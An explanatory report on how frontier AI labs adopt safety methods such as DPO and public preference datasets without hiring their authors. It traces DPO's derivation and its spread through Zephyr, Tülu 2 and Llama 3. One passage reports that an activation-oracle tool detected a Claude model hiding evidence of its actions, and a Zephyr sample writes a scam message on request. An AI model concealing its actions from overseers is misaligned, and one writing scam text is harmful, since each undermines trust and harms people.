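# Safety methods that frontier AI labs adopted without hiring their authors

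## What it means to adopt a method without its authors

AI safety research produces methods for making AI models do what people intend and keeping them from causing harm. Some of these methods come from frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable models of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many others come from universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, who do not train such models, so their methods are used in these models only if a lab adopts them. Adoption here means documented use of a method in training, testing or protecting a model that the lab releases.

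A common explanation of adoption is that a method enters a lab mainly when its inventor joins. Inventors leave much of what makes a method work out of their papers, so a lab that has only the paper may fail to reproduce it. Labs are also busy, so a method needs someone inside to argue for it and see it put to use. Chris Olah's career fits this explanation. He has worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, at Google Brain from 2015 to 2018, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a history of the leading models, calls his research the foundation of Anthropic's safety methodology.

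The belief that making a difference to AI safety requires a job at a lab has shaped careers. In *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a security specialist recalls having reached that conclusion by 2021, but has since dropped it.

### How good the case for hiring is

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) defines tacit knowledge as the unwritten insights a person needs to carry out well-defined tasks. Experts must be directly involved in passing it on, so their time limits how much can be passed on. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI companies in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, citing older research in which firms "learn by hiring" from knowledge-rich employers. They used a database of some 535 million employment records to reconstruct the moves of AI workers between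 firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of receiving firms took 73 percent of the inflow in 2022, up from about 56 percent in 2010. Because the data don't track techniques, they support the claim that firms learn by hiring only if one already accepts that know-how moved with the workers.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, offers better evidence on the need for a champion. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that he and his colleagues on the safety team are "much better placed" than anyone outside to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's model. They know which evaluations the decision makers care about, some of which are not public. They also know to check how often a monitor flags harmless requests, which papers often skip, and they can write the code themselves.

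Nanda is describing his own team's advantages, but he also advised outsiders to produce work convincing enough that a lab's safety team would spend its own time on it. The author then stays outside the lab while someone inside champions the work. *Ten people on the inside* proposes much the same division of labour, with a handful of safety-minded staff at each developer and a larger number of outsiders doing research that those staff can use.

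In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team argues that outside work has an effect only if the people who work on the system read it, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it. The researcher also says that most promising safety agendas were developed elsewhere and later imported into the labs, most recently AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. "Imported" could mean that a lab hired the people behind a method, ran a joint project with them, or had an engineer who read their paper. Only the last two would show that a lab can adopt a method without hiring the people who developed it.

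So a counterexample has to show that a particular frontier lab took a method from outside work, instead of arriving at it independently, and that none of the method's authors worked for the lab at the time. The method can still have had a champion at the lab, since somebody there always has to approve the change, but the champion can't have been one of the authors.

"Mainly" is a claim about proportions, so no number of counterexamples can settle it without a full list of the methods that labs use, which nobody has. A few good cases would prove only that labs can adopt a method without hiring its authors.

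### Where a method can enter

A method can enter a lab at four stages. The earliest is the training data. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. An outsider can supply examples or a rule for filtering them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that adding new data to the later training costs basically nothing.

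Next comes post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Much of it runs on preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. Asked how to treat a burn, a model might recommend cool running water in one answer and butter in the other, and the label would favour the water. A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

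exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over many prompts and answers, the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

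*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the assistant gives to the answer and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gave to it before this training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Without it the assistant can wander off into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the subject of the next section, works from the same preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

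A fair amount of the know-how needed for RLHF goes unwritten. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns of many small implementation details. For example, if answers regularly hit the length limit and break off, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything it was trained on, and its scores become unpredictable. Popular open-source tools handle such details quite differently from one another. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes how hard outsiders had found it to reproduce OpenAI's training pipeline. Its researchers reproduced the main trends of an earlier, simpler OpenAI project on summarising text, and wrote down more than 20 details that affect the result.

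This partly supports the hiring claim, because OpenAI's papers had not been enough. But people can recover the missing know-how by experiment and publish it for anyone to read, so hiring the inventor is only one way to get it, though a quick one.

The third stage is testing before release. A lab tests the new model for dangerous knowledge, deception or weakness under attack, and reports the results in a model card, which some developers call a system card. Outsiders can contribute the test questions, the attacks or the software that runs them.

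The last stage is the safeguards around the deployed model. These include classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones, and limits on what a model can do with the tools it controls. Even within this stage, some methods are much easier to introduce than others. Nanda says a classifier that sees only text meets less resistance than a change to the code that serves the model to users, because many other teams depend on that code.

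### Grading the evidence of adoption

Labs rarely announce whose idea they used, so the evidence comes in grades. From strongest to weakest:

1. The developer names the method in its training report. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the models that used DPO, and cites the companies' own technical reports for both.
2. The developer changes a product and credits the outside work. This ties the change to the work, though it may leave unclear how much of the method the developer took over.
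3. The developer reports a result on an outside test. The lab certainly ran the test. Whether the score changed anything about the model is another matter.
4. Outsiders infer use from resemblance. Two groups can have the same idea, so this is a lead to follow up and little more.

Labs that keep their models closed leave mostly the weaker kinds of evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but some developers had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, which makes adoption harder to study because a lab can mix an outside dataset into its own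 and leave no sign of it in the finished model.

Test results are easier to find. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report scores on standard capability benchmarks, but that reporting on benchmarks for responsible AI, which covers safety, fairness and privacy, "remains sparse". Both findings can be true if labs mostly describe risk tests they designed themselves. This is bad for outside authors, because a lab can borrow the idea of their test without naming the test.

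Some adoption leaves no public record. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former lab staff. One former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and another said that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally". The post also cites a press report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

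A lab's silence about a method is therefore poor evidence that the lab doesn't use it. The best-documented cases in later sections will tend to come from developers that publish detailed training reports, often alongside models that anyone can download, and these developers may not be typical. Even releasing models openly doesn't guarantee much transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 on the transparency index.

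### Grading the authors' distance

The other half of a counterexample concerns people, and "outside the lab" also comes in degrees.

| Author's position | Bearing on the hiring claim |
|---|---|
| No tie to the adopting lab | A clear counterexample |
| A tie short of employment, such as an advisory role, board seat, internship, fellowship or contract | A counterexample on paper, but the tie may have carried know-how or won the method a hearing |
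| Hired after adoption | The hire cannot explain the first use, though it may explain later ones |
| Hired before adoption | Fits the hiring claim |

Many cases fall in the middle of this scale. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a post from 2026, follows one line of work on activation oracles, a way of putting a model's internal activity into words. The activation oracles paper came out of MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, in December 2025. Within months, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos described a tool based on it, which had helped to detect the model hiding evidence of what it had done. The method apparently spread quickly on its own merits, but according to the post, many of the people behind this and related work also collaborated with labs or joined them along the way. A yes or no answer to whether the authors were outsiders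 would leave out part of this history.

Even in the top row, "no tie" can only mean no tie on the public record. Nanda pointed out to 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers know somebody at a lab, and he praised Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, for talking to lab staff throughout a project. Researchers and lab staff can share a good deal of know-how in these conversations, and nobody files a record of them.

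Which row a case belongs in depends on whether the lab began using the method before or after it hired the inventor. Public dates often don't settle this, because a model's release date only shows that the lab was using the method by then. Suppose a lab releases a model in July that uses a certain method, and the method's inventor joined in May. Going by the release date, the hire came first. But the lab had probably decided how to train the model some time before May, and the inventor may have arrived to find the method already in use.

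A footnote by Wan and colleagues is a model for disclosing an author's move to a lab. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's authors, joined Google, which the index scores, in October 2025. Wan and colleagues give the month and state that the scores were final before then and that he had no part in the project afterwards. Most safety methods have no such note, so readers have to work out the order of events from staff pages, CVs and the affiliations printed on papers.

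Which lab hired the author also matters. Suppose two labs adopt a method from the same paper, and a year later one of them hires the paper's author. The other lab has still adopted the method without hiring her. The same is true of the hiring lab during the first year, but its later models are less clear cases because she was there to improve the method and argue for keeping it. The claim that a lab adopted the method without its author can therefore be true of one lab but false or unknowable for the lab that employs her. Papers with several authors are harder to classify, since one may join a lab while the rest stay at a university.

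### What counts as a safety method

In this report, a safety method is a technique, dataset or test used to make a model follow its users' and developers' intentions, refuse harmful requests or withstand attacks, or to check whether it does, even if it also serves other purposes. *Toward safety case inspired basic research* lists both RLHF and DPO as applied safety research, alongside tests that examine a model from the outside.

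Many people would object to that list. RLHF began as a way of aligning models with human wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which paid for more work on making models powerful. *On closed-door AI safety research* classes it as a grey area for this reason. DPO and several of the datasets that developers use with it have the same dual role. Such methods belong on the list because they include some of the best-documented cases of adoption. But a lab that adopts DPO because it is simpler to run than RLHF has an ordinary engineering reason, so its choice is little evidence of whether labs would adopt an outsider's method that only made their models safer.

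## Direct preference optimization, from paper to production models

Six researchers at Stanford University released direct preference optimization (DPO) on 29 May 2023. In July 2024 Meta mentioned DPO by name and cited their paper in the technical report for Llama 3, whose largest model performed about as well as GPT-4. Such explicit credit is the strongest grade of evidence that a lab has adopted outside work.

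DPO was attractive because it was simple. In RLHF, the assistant has to generate new answers throughout training for the reward model to score. The usual learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under RLHF's own assumptions, developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train on the preference data with one loss function.

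### The derivation

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to find the model π that maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

As before, π_ref is the starting model, or reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The average is over prompts and the answers π generates. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

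Suppose for a moment that someone hands us the true reward. The best model then has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling divides by the partition function *Z*(*x*), which is the sum of π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) over every possible answer to the prompt. If the reference model is evenly split between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1, the best model picks the better answer 73 percent of the time. Halving β weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model and raises the figure to 88 percent.

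The proof starts by dividing the original goal by −β, which turns it into minimising the average of log [π / π_ref] − *r* / β. Substituting the formula for π\* turns this expression into log [π / π\*] − log *Z*(*x*). The first term averages to the KL divergence between π and π\*, which can't go below zero and reaches zero only when the two models are the same. The second term doesn't depend on π, so π\* is the best choice.

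As a recipe the formula is no use, because nobody can add up a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

This expresses any reward through the model that is best for it. The awkward sum is still there, but it drops out at the next step. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and subtracting one from the other removes it. Write *y*_w for the answer that people chose and *y*_l for the one they rejected. The probability of their choice is then

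σ( β log [π\*(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π\*(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) converts the gap into a probability. The remaining unknown is π\*. DPO puts the model in training in its place and adjusts that model until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] )

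The DPO loss is the one developers already used to train reward models, except that β log [π / π_ref] replaces the reward. This quantity, called the implicit reward, can score any answer, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that losing *Z*(*x*) does not restrict the kinds of reward the method can handle. Two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best model. Each family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one member of the form β log [π / π_ref], so DPO can represent any set of preferences that an ordinary reward model of this kind could.

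DPO's equivalence with RLHF applies to the optimum, and it assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a limited set of preference pairs, the two methods can produce different models. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, while PPO trains on answers the model generates during training.

### What one training step does

The gradient is the direction in which training moves the model. For each pair, a DPO step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the size of the step is proportional to

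β σ( *r̂*(*x*, *y*_l) − *r̂*(*x*, *y*_w) )

where *r̂* is the implicit reward. If the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, σ is close to 1 and the pair counts almost fully. If the model already has them well apart in the right order, σ is close to 0 and the pair hardly matters any more. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that pushed the two probabilities apart without this weighting, the model fell to pieces. Asked to summarise a forum post, it produced the word "when" over and over.

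With β at 0.1, the loss for a single pair of answers can be calculated from four log-probabilities, which are negative and closer to zero for more likely answers. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −44. After some training, the model gives them −40 and −45. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. The margin between them is 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

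Before training, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was 0.693, its value at even odds. Training has raised the model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer from 50 to about 57 percent, and lowered the weight on this pair from 0.5 to about 0.43. The reference model's original two-point preference for the chosen answer doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference model.

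A developer needs the preference pairs, a frozen copy of the starting model and the model in training. The model generates no new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues included working code for the loss, under a dozen lines long, in an appendix.

### The Stanford experiments

The first experiment used a task where the true reward was available. GPT-2-large, a small language model, had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The classifier also labelled the training data, which consisted of four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, or six pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the most reward at every level of drift from the starting model. It beat PPO even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model.

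For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to compare each version's summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, with each method at its best setting for randomness. DPO also led on news articles, which neither version had trained on, by 36 percent to 26. Because GPT-4 is a questionable judge, the team also asked human volunteers to compare DPO's and PPO's summaries directly. The volunteers chose DPO's 58 percent of the time, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

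The dialogue experiment is a weaker comparison because the team had no working PPO model to test DPO against. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had published. They tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or setting that made it better than the base model. As a substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

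By mid-2023, labs had a proof, a page of code, and head-to-head results in which DPO beat PPO on two tasks. Those results came from the method's inventors, Rafailov and colleagues, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and listed much larger models as future work.

### From the paper to Zephyr and Tülu 2

The first DPO models to draw wide attention came more than four months after DPO's release, according to Lambert's Stanford lecture *Life after DPO* (2024). In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, he attributes the delay to the search for the right data and settings, above all "surprisingly low learning rates". The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

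Meanwhile, DPO was becoming easier to try. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains software for training them, added it to its post-training library. Users have to supply little more than a model name and a dataset of preference pairs. The documentation, *DPO Trainer*, credits Kashif Rasul with the code. It doesn't date the first version, but the company's researchers were training with the library by October 2023.

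Rasul was also on the team that produced the first prominent DPO model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 200,000 example conversations. They then trained it with DPO on a public set of about 64,000 prompts, each with several answers rated by GPT-4. Training took two to four hours on 16 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and had gone through full RLHF, scored 6.86.

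Zephyr's team also tested which training steps mattered. In shorter runs, the model scored 6.64 after ordinary training on example conversations and 7.00 when DPO followed. More ordinary training on the best-rated answers, in place of DPO, made it slightly worse (6.19), so some of DPO's gain came from the contrast between good and bad answers. DPO without the first stage scored only 4.76, because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. After one pass through the data, the model had practically memorised which answer in each pair was preferred. To the team's surprise, this did no harm, and they trained the final model for three passes.

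Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of the 2 × 10⁻⁵ they used in the preceding stage. Lambert credits Zephyr with discovering the "weird low" values that then became standard. The appendix to the Stanford DPO paper had already given a default of 1 × 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's rate. Outsiders seem to have lacked a reason to trust such an unusually low rate on a current model until Zephyr's results provided one.

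Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) answered the question about size a month later in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. At the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, they applied Zephyr's settings to Tülu 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. To their surprise, the settings worked unchanged, though training the largest model took about a week. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, rose from 86.6 to 95.1 percent. In the smallest model, the share of toxic text on a test designed to provoke it fell from 7 to 0.5 percent. But the largest model's score for answering questions in many languages dropped from 53.6 to 35.8.

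Knowledge also spread through personal contact in these months. Tunstall and colleagues thank Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Archit Sharma, the DPO paper's three lead authors, for sharing their insights. Ivison and colleagues thank Mitchell and Rafailov for discussions of DPO training. Lambert is an author of both the Zephyr and the Tülu 2 papers, so the settings moved from one organisation to the other with a person who knew them. The hiring claim would predict that know-how spreads this way, but here it spread between two outside groups that then published everything. By the end of 2023 anyone at a frontier lab could read the settings, download the models and rerun the code.

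Neither project was mainly about safety. Tunstall and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness and left harmful outputs for later work. In one of their published samples, the DPO model writes a scam text message on request, then adds a disclaimer that the message is for educational purposes.

### What Meta did with it

In mid-2023 Meta still favoured reinforcement learning. Its report on Llama 2, which Lambert quotes in his lecture, called the technique "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers said they chose a simpler procedure with DPO because reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. They also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions,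 but they gave no figures for the comparison.

Post-training ran for six rounds, each of which went roughly like this:

1. Annotators talk to several versions of the model. For each prompt they compare two answers from different versions, mark how much better one is, and sometimes edit the winner to improve it further.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
3. For each prompt the current best model writes between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picks one.
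4. Meta trains the model on these selected answers, together with synthetic and hand-written examples.
5. DPO then trains the result on preference pairs, mostly from the latest batches.

Meta replaced PPO with DPO but kept a separate reward model to select samples, even though the Stanford paper's main point was that DPO doesn't need one.

For the DPO step, Meta set β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁵, and made two changes to the loss. The first was to leave out formatting tokens, which mark where a message begins and ends. Chosen and rejected answers both contain these tokens, so the loss had been raising and lowering their probability at the same time. Meta's researchers suspected that this made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or break off abruptly. Training became more stable after the change.

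The second change added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely, which the ordinary DPO loss doesn't guarantee. Meta credits the idea to 2024 papers by other researchers.

| | Stanford paper | Zephyr | Tülu 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 | October 2023 | November 2023 | July 2024 |
| Largest model (parameters) | 6 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
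| β | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Who judged the pairs | People or a classifier | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | People, in six rounds |

The table gives some idea of how much a lab could have learned from the paper alone. The loss function and the usual value of β carried over to a model 67 times as large. But Meta's learning rate was twenty times Zephyr's, though the two projects differed in so many other ways that the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Meta's data collection was closer to the original paper's method than Zephyr's was. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with pairs of responses written by the starting model, and mention existing datasets as the practical shortcut. Meta could afford to collect new pairs from its latest models in every round.

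The paper supplied the core of the method, and the rest was ordinary engineering by people with plenty of compute and a steady supply of annotators. Meta's researchers attribute their changes to their own observations and other published work, and none to private advice from Stanford. This fits the view that labs can recover missing know-how by experiment. It also suggests that a lab with less money than Meta would have relied much more on Zephyr and Tülu 2.

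Nvidia, the other large developer on Lambert's list of those that used DPO or a variant of it, released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024.

### The case against DPO

Most controlled comparisons contradict Meta's preference for DPO over PPO. In his lecture, Lambert presented preliminary results from an experiment on the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2. DPO brought small gains with Anthropic's human-labelled data and larger ones with the data used for Zephyr. Switching to PPO with the Zephyr data improved the model further on several measures. The team's summary was "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". In his textbook, Lambert cites the finished paper on this experiment and two studies by other teams, and says DPO was "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in all three.

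These results don't necessarily contradict Meta's. A controlled comparison holds the data fixed and measures which algorithm produces the better model, but a lab also has to consider time and hardware. PPO must generate text throughout training, which Lambert's team found very slow, and a 70-billion-parameter model with a reward model of the same size barely fitted on their system of 512 processor cores. If using DPO leaves room for another round of fresh data, the lab may end up with a better model. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

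A more basic flaw is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. In the worked example, the chosen answer rose from −42 to −40 and the rejected one fell from −44 to −45. If the chosen answer instead fell to −43 and the rejected one to −48, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, but the chosen answer would be only about 37 percent as likely as it was at the start. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically works by suppressing the rejected answer rather than promoting the chosen one.

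Some of the lost probability can go to answers that appear in neither half of the pair. According to Lambert, researchers have suggested that this makes behaviour outside the training data more likely, though its practical effect is still unclear. In safety training, if the chosen answer is a careful refusal, the model could drift away from both the refusal and the harmful answer, towards an answer that no annotator reviewed. Meta's extra term, with a weight of 0.2, works against this.

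DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models or by earlier versions of the same one. Online DPO, a later variant, has the current model write new pairs of answers during training and has them judged. This helps, but it brings back text generation and usually some kind of reward model, so it loses much of DPO's original simplicity.

The largest change since Llama 3 has been the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them mainly with reinforcement learning, because a program can often check a mathematical answer or a piece of code without preference pairs. Lambert expects spending on this training to improve reinforcement learning tools generally, which would make reinforcement learning's small lead over DPO in learning from preferences last.

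### DPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute trained its next family of models, *Tulu 3* (2024), with ordinary training on examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Several developers have since used both methods but arranged them differently.

The best account of what DPO now requires comes from the institute's Olmo 3, released in late 2025. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, begin with an experiment on a model that scored 76.0 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. Training it directly on answers from a model slightly weaker than itself lowered the score to 70.3, and answers from a much weaker one lowered it to 46.4. Training it with DPO on pairs of answers from those two models, with the stronger model's answer always marked as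 chosen, raised the score to 81.5. Geng's explanation, called the delta learning hypothesis, is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is.

The Olmo 3 team used this idea, with chosen answers from a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen model of 0.6 billion. Another open project, SmolLM3, arrived at the same pairing independently. Getting it to work in a full-scale model still took a lot of effort. At one point the Olmo model introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It also did better on tests for made-up facts while seeming to make up more of them in conversation, which the team traced to a bias towards long answers. The team couldn't simply apply DPO to the best model from the previous stage, because a starting model that looked worse sometimes ended up much better after DPO. Much of the work was still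 trial and error two and a half years after the paper, even though the code and dozens of earlier recipes were public.

Other teams could then copy the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's later behaviour, used Olmo 3's DPO settings in Hugging Face's trainer. The main change was to shorten the texts. Each run took five hours on six chips.

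In *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on its small reasoning models, the French company Mistral describes using online DPO last, after reinforcement learning, to improve the models' conversational manner. Mistral removes the model's reasoning before a reward model scores the answers, so that only the final answer counts. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) describes a similar order for an open model with 70 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning followed by DPO on a fixed dataset and then online DPO. The developers used DPO for general qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and a newer method, self-distillation policy optimization, to align the model with their charter.

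*Thomson* (2026), an August report on adapting existing models for national use, describes two stages of DPO. The first brought some of the largest gains in safety and values, along with small losses in coding and writing. The second prepares the model for reinforcement learning as a research assistant. For this stage, the developers identified the key decisions in long research sessions, such as whether to look something up before answering, and paired a better choice with a worse one for each.

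None of these models was among the most capable of its time, so they are better evidence of DPO's standing with open developers than of its use at the frontier. There is very little public evidence about closed models. Lambert's lecture lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products that rely on RLHF, "both on and off the record", but doesn't establish which algorithm their developers use today. His textbook says that people "in top labs were getting immense benefit out of DPO" during the early debate about it, but names no lab or model. He is well placed to know, but his secondhand account is weaker evidence than a training report. The closed labs' silence doesn't show that they avoid DPO. Llama 3 is still the documented frontier case, alongside Nemotron-4 340B.

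### The rival from inside Google

In May 2023, shortly before DPO appeared, researchers at Google released SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), which also trains a model directly on preference pairs. Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern algorithm of this type.

The main difference is the shape of the loss. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows, and reaches zero at a set margin. Hugging Face's DPO trainer includes a version that measures the gap relative to a reference model, as later researchers proposed. In the worked example, where the log-probabilities had moved apart by 3 points, this version gives a loss of 0.7 with β at 0.1. At 10 points the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. DPO's loss at 10 points is still about 0.31, so the pair continues to affect training, though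 less and less as the gap grows.

The difference is probably too small to explain why one method spread and the other did not. Lambert attributes SLiC-HF's failure to catch on to "a combination of factors" without listing them, and says the adoption of research methods is hard to untangle. Google may have used SLiC-HF in its own models without saying so. Still, Meta and Nvidia used the Stanford method in their models, even though SLiC-HF would have had the advantage if having the inventors on staff mattered most.

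## Public preference datasets and the models trained on them

DPO and RLHF both train models on preference data, which is expensive to collect. In *llama 2 from meta*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimates that Meta spent roughly $25 million on Llama 2's preference data, assuming market rates. Several groups have published preference datasets that anyone can download. The labels in these datasets contain somebody's judgment of what a good answer is, so a lab that trains on one adopts that judgment along with the technique.

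### From a prompt to a labelled pair

Building a preference dataset requires prompts, at least two answers to each, and a judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data, usually called HH. Paid workers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model and asked for help with whatever they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two answers, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, which counts as the rejected answer.

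An invented record of this kind might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My basil plant is drooping. What should I do? |
| Chosen answer | Feel the soil. If it is dry, water the plant well. If it is wet, let the top dry out first. |
| Rejected answer | Water it twice a day until it recovers. |

If a reward model in training scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen answer a 69 percent probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.37. DPO would use the same preference record to train the assistant directly, instead of a reward model.

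A judge who grades four answers to one prompt produces up to six pairs at once.

Turning a judgment into a pair throws away how strongly the judge felt. Anthropic dropped the comparisons where workers had only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. Meta kept more of this information. According to its report *Llama 2* (2023), annotators rated the chosen answer on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and the reward model had to separate the scores further when the preference was strong:

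L = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l) − *m* )

Here *m* is a margin that grows with the rating. If the annotator strongly preferred the first basil answer and the margin were 1, a gap of 0.8 would be smaller than the margin, and the loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.80.

### Data that Anthropic and OpenAI released

HH contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic collected them in three batches, using better models each time, and updated the models about once a week during the last batch. Anyone can download the comparisons, but the answers they compare came from Anthropic's 2022 models.

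The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

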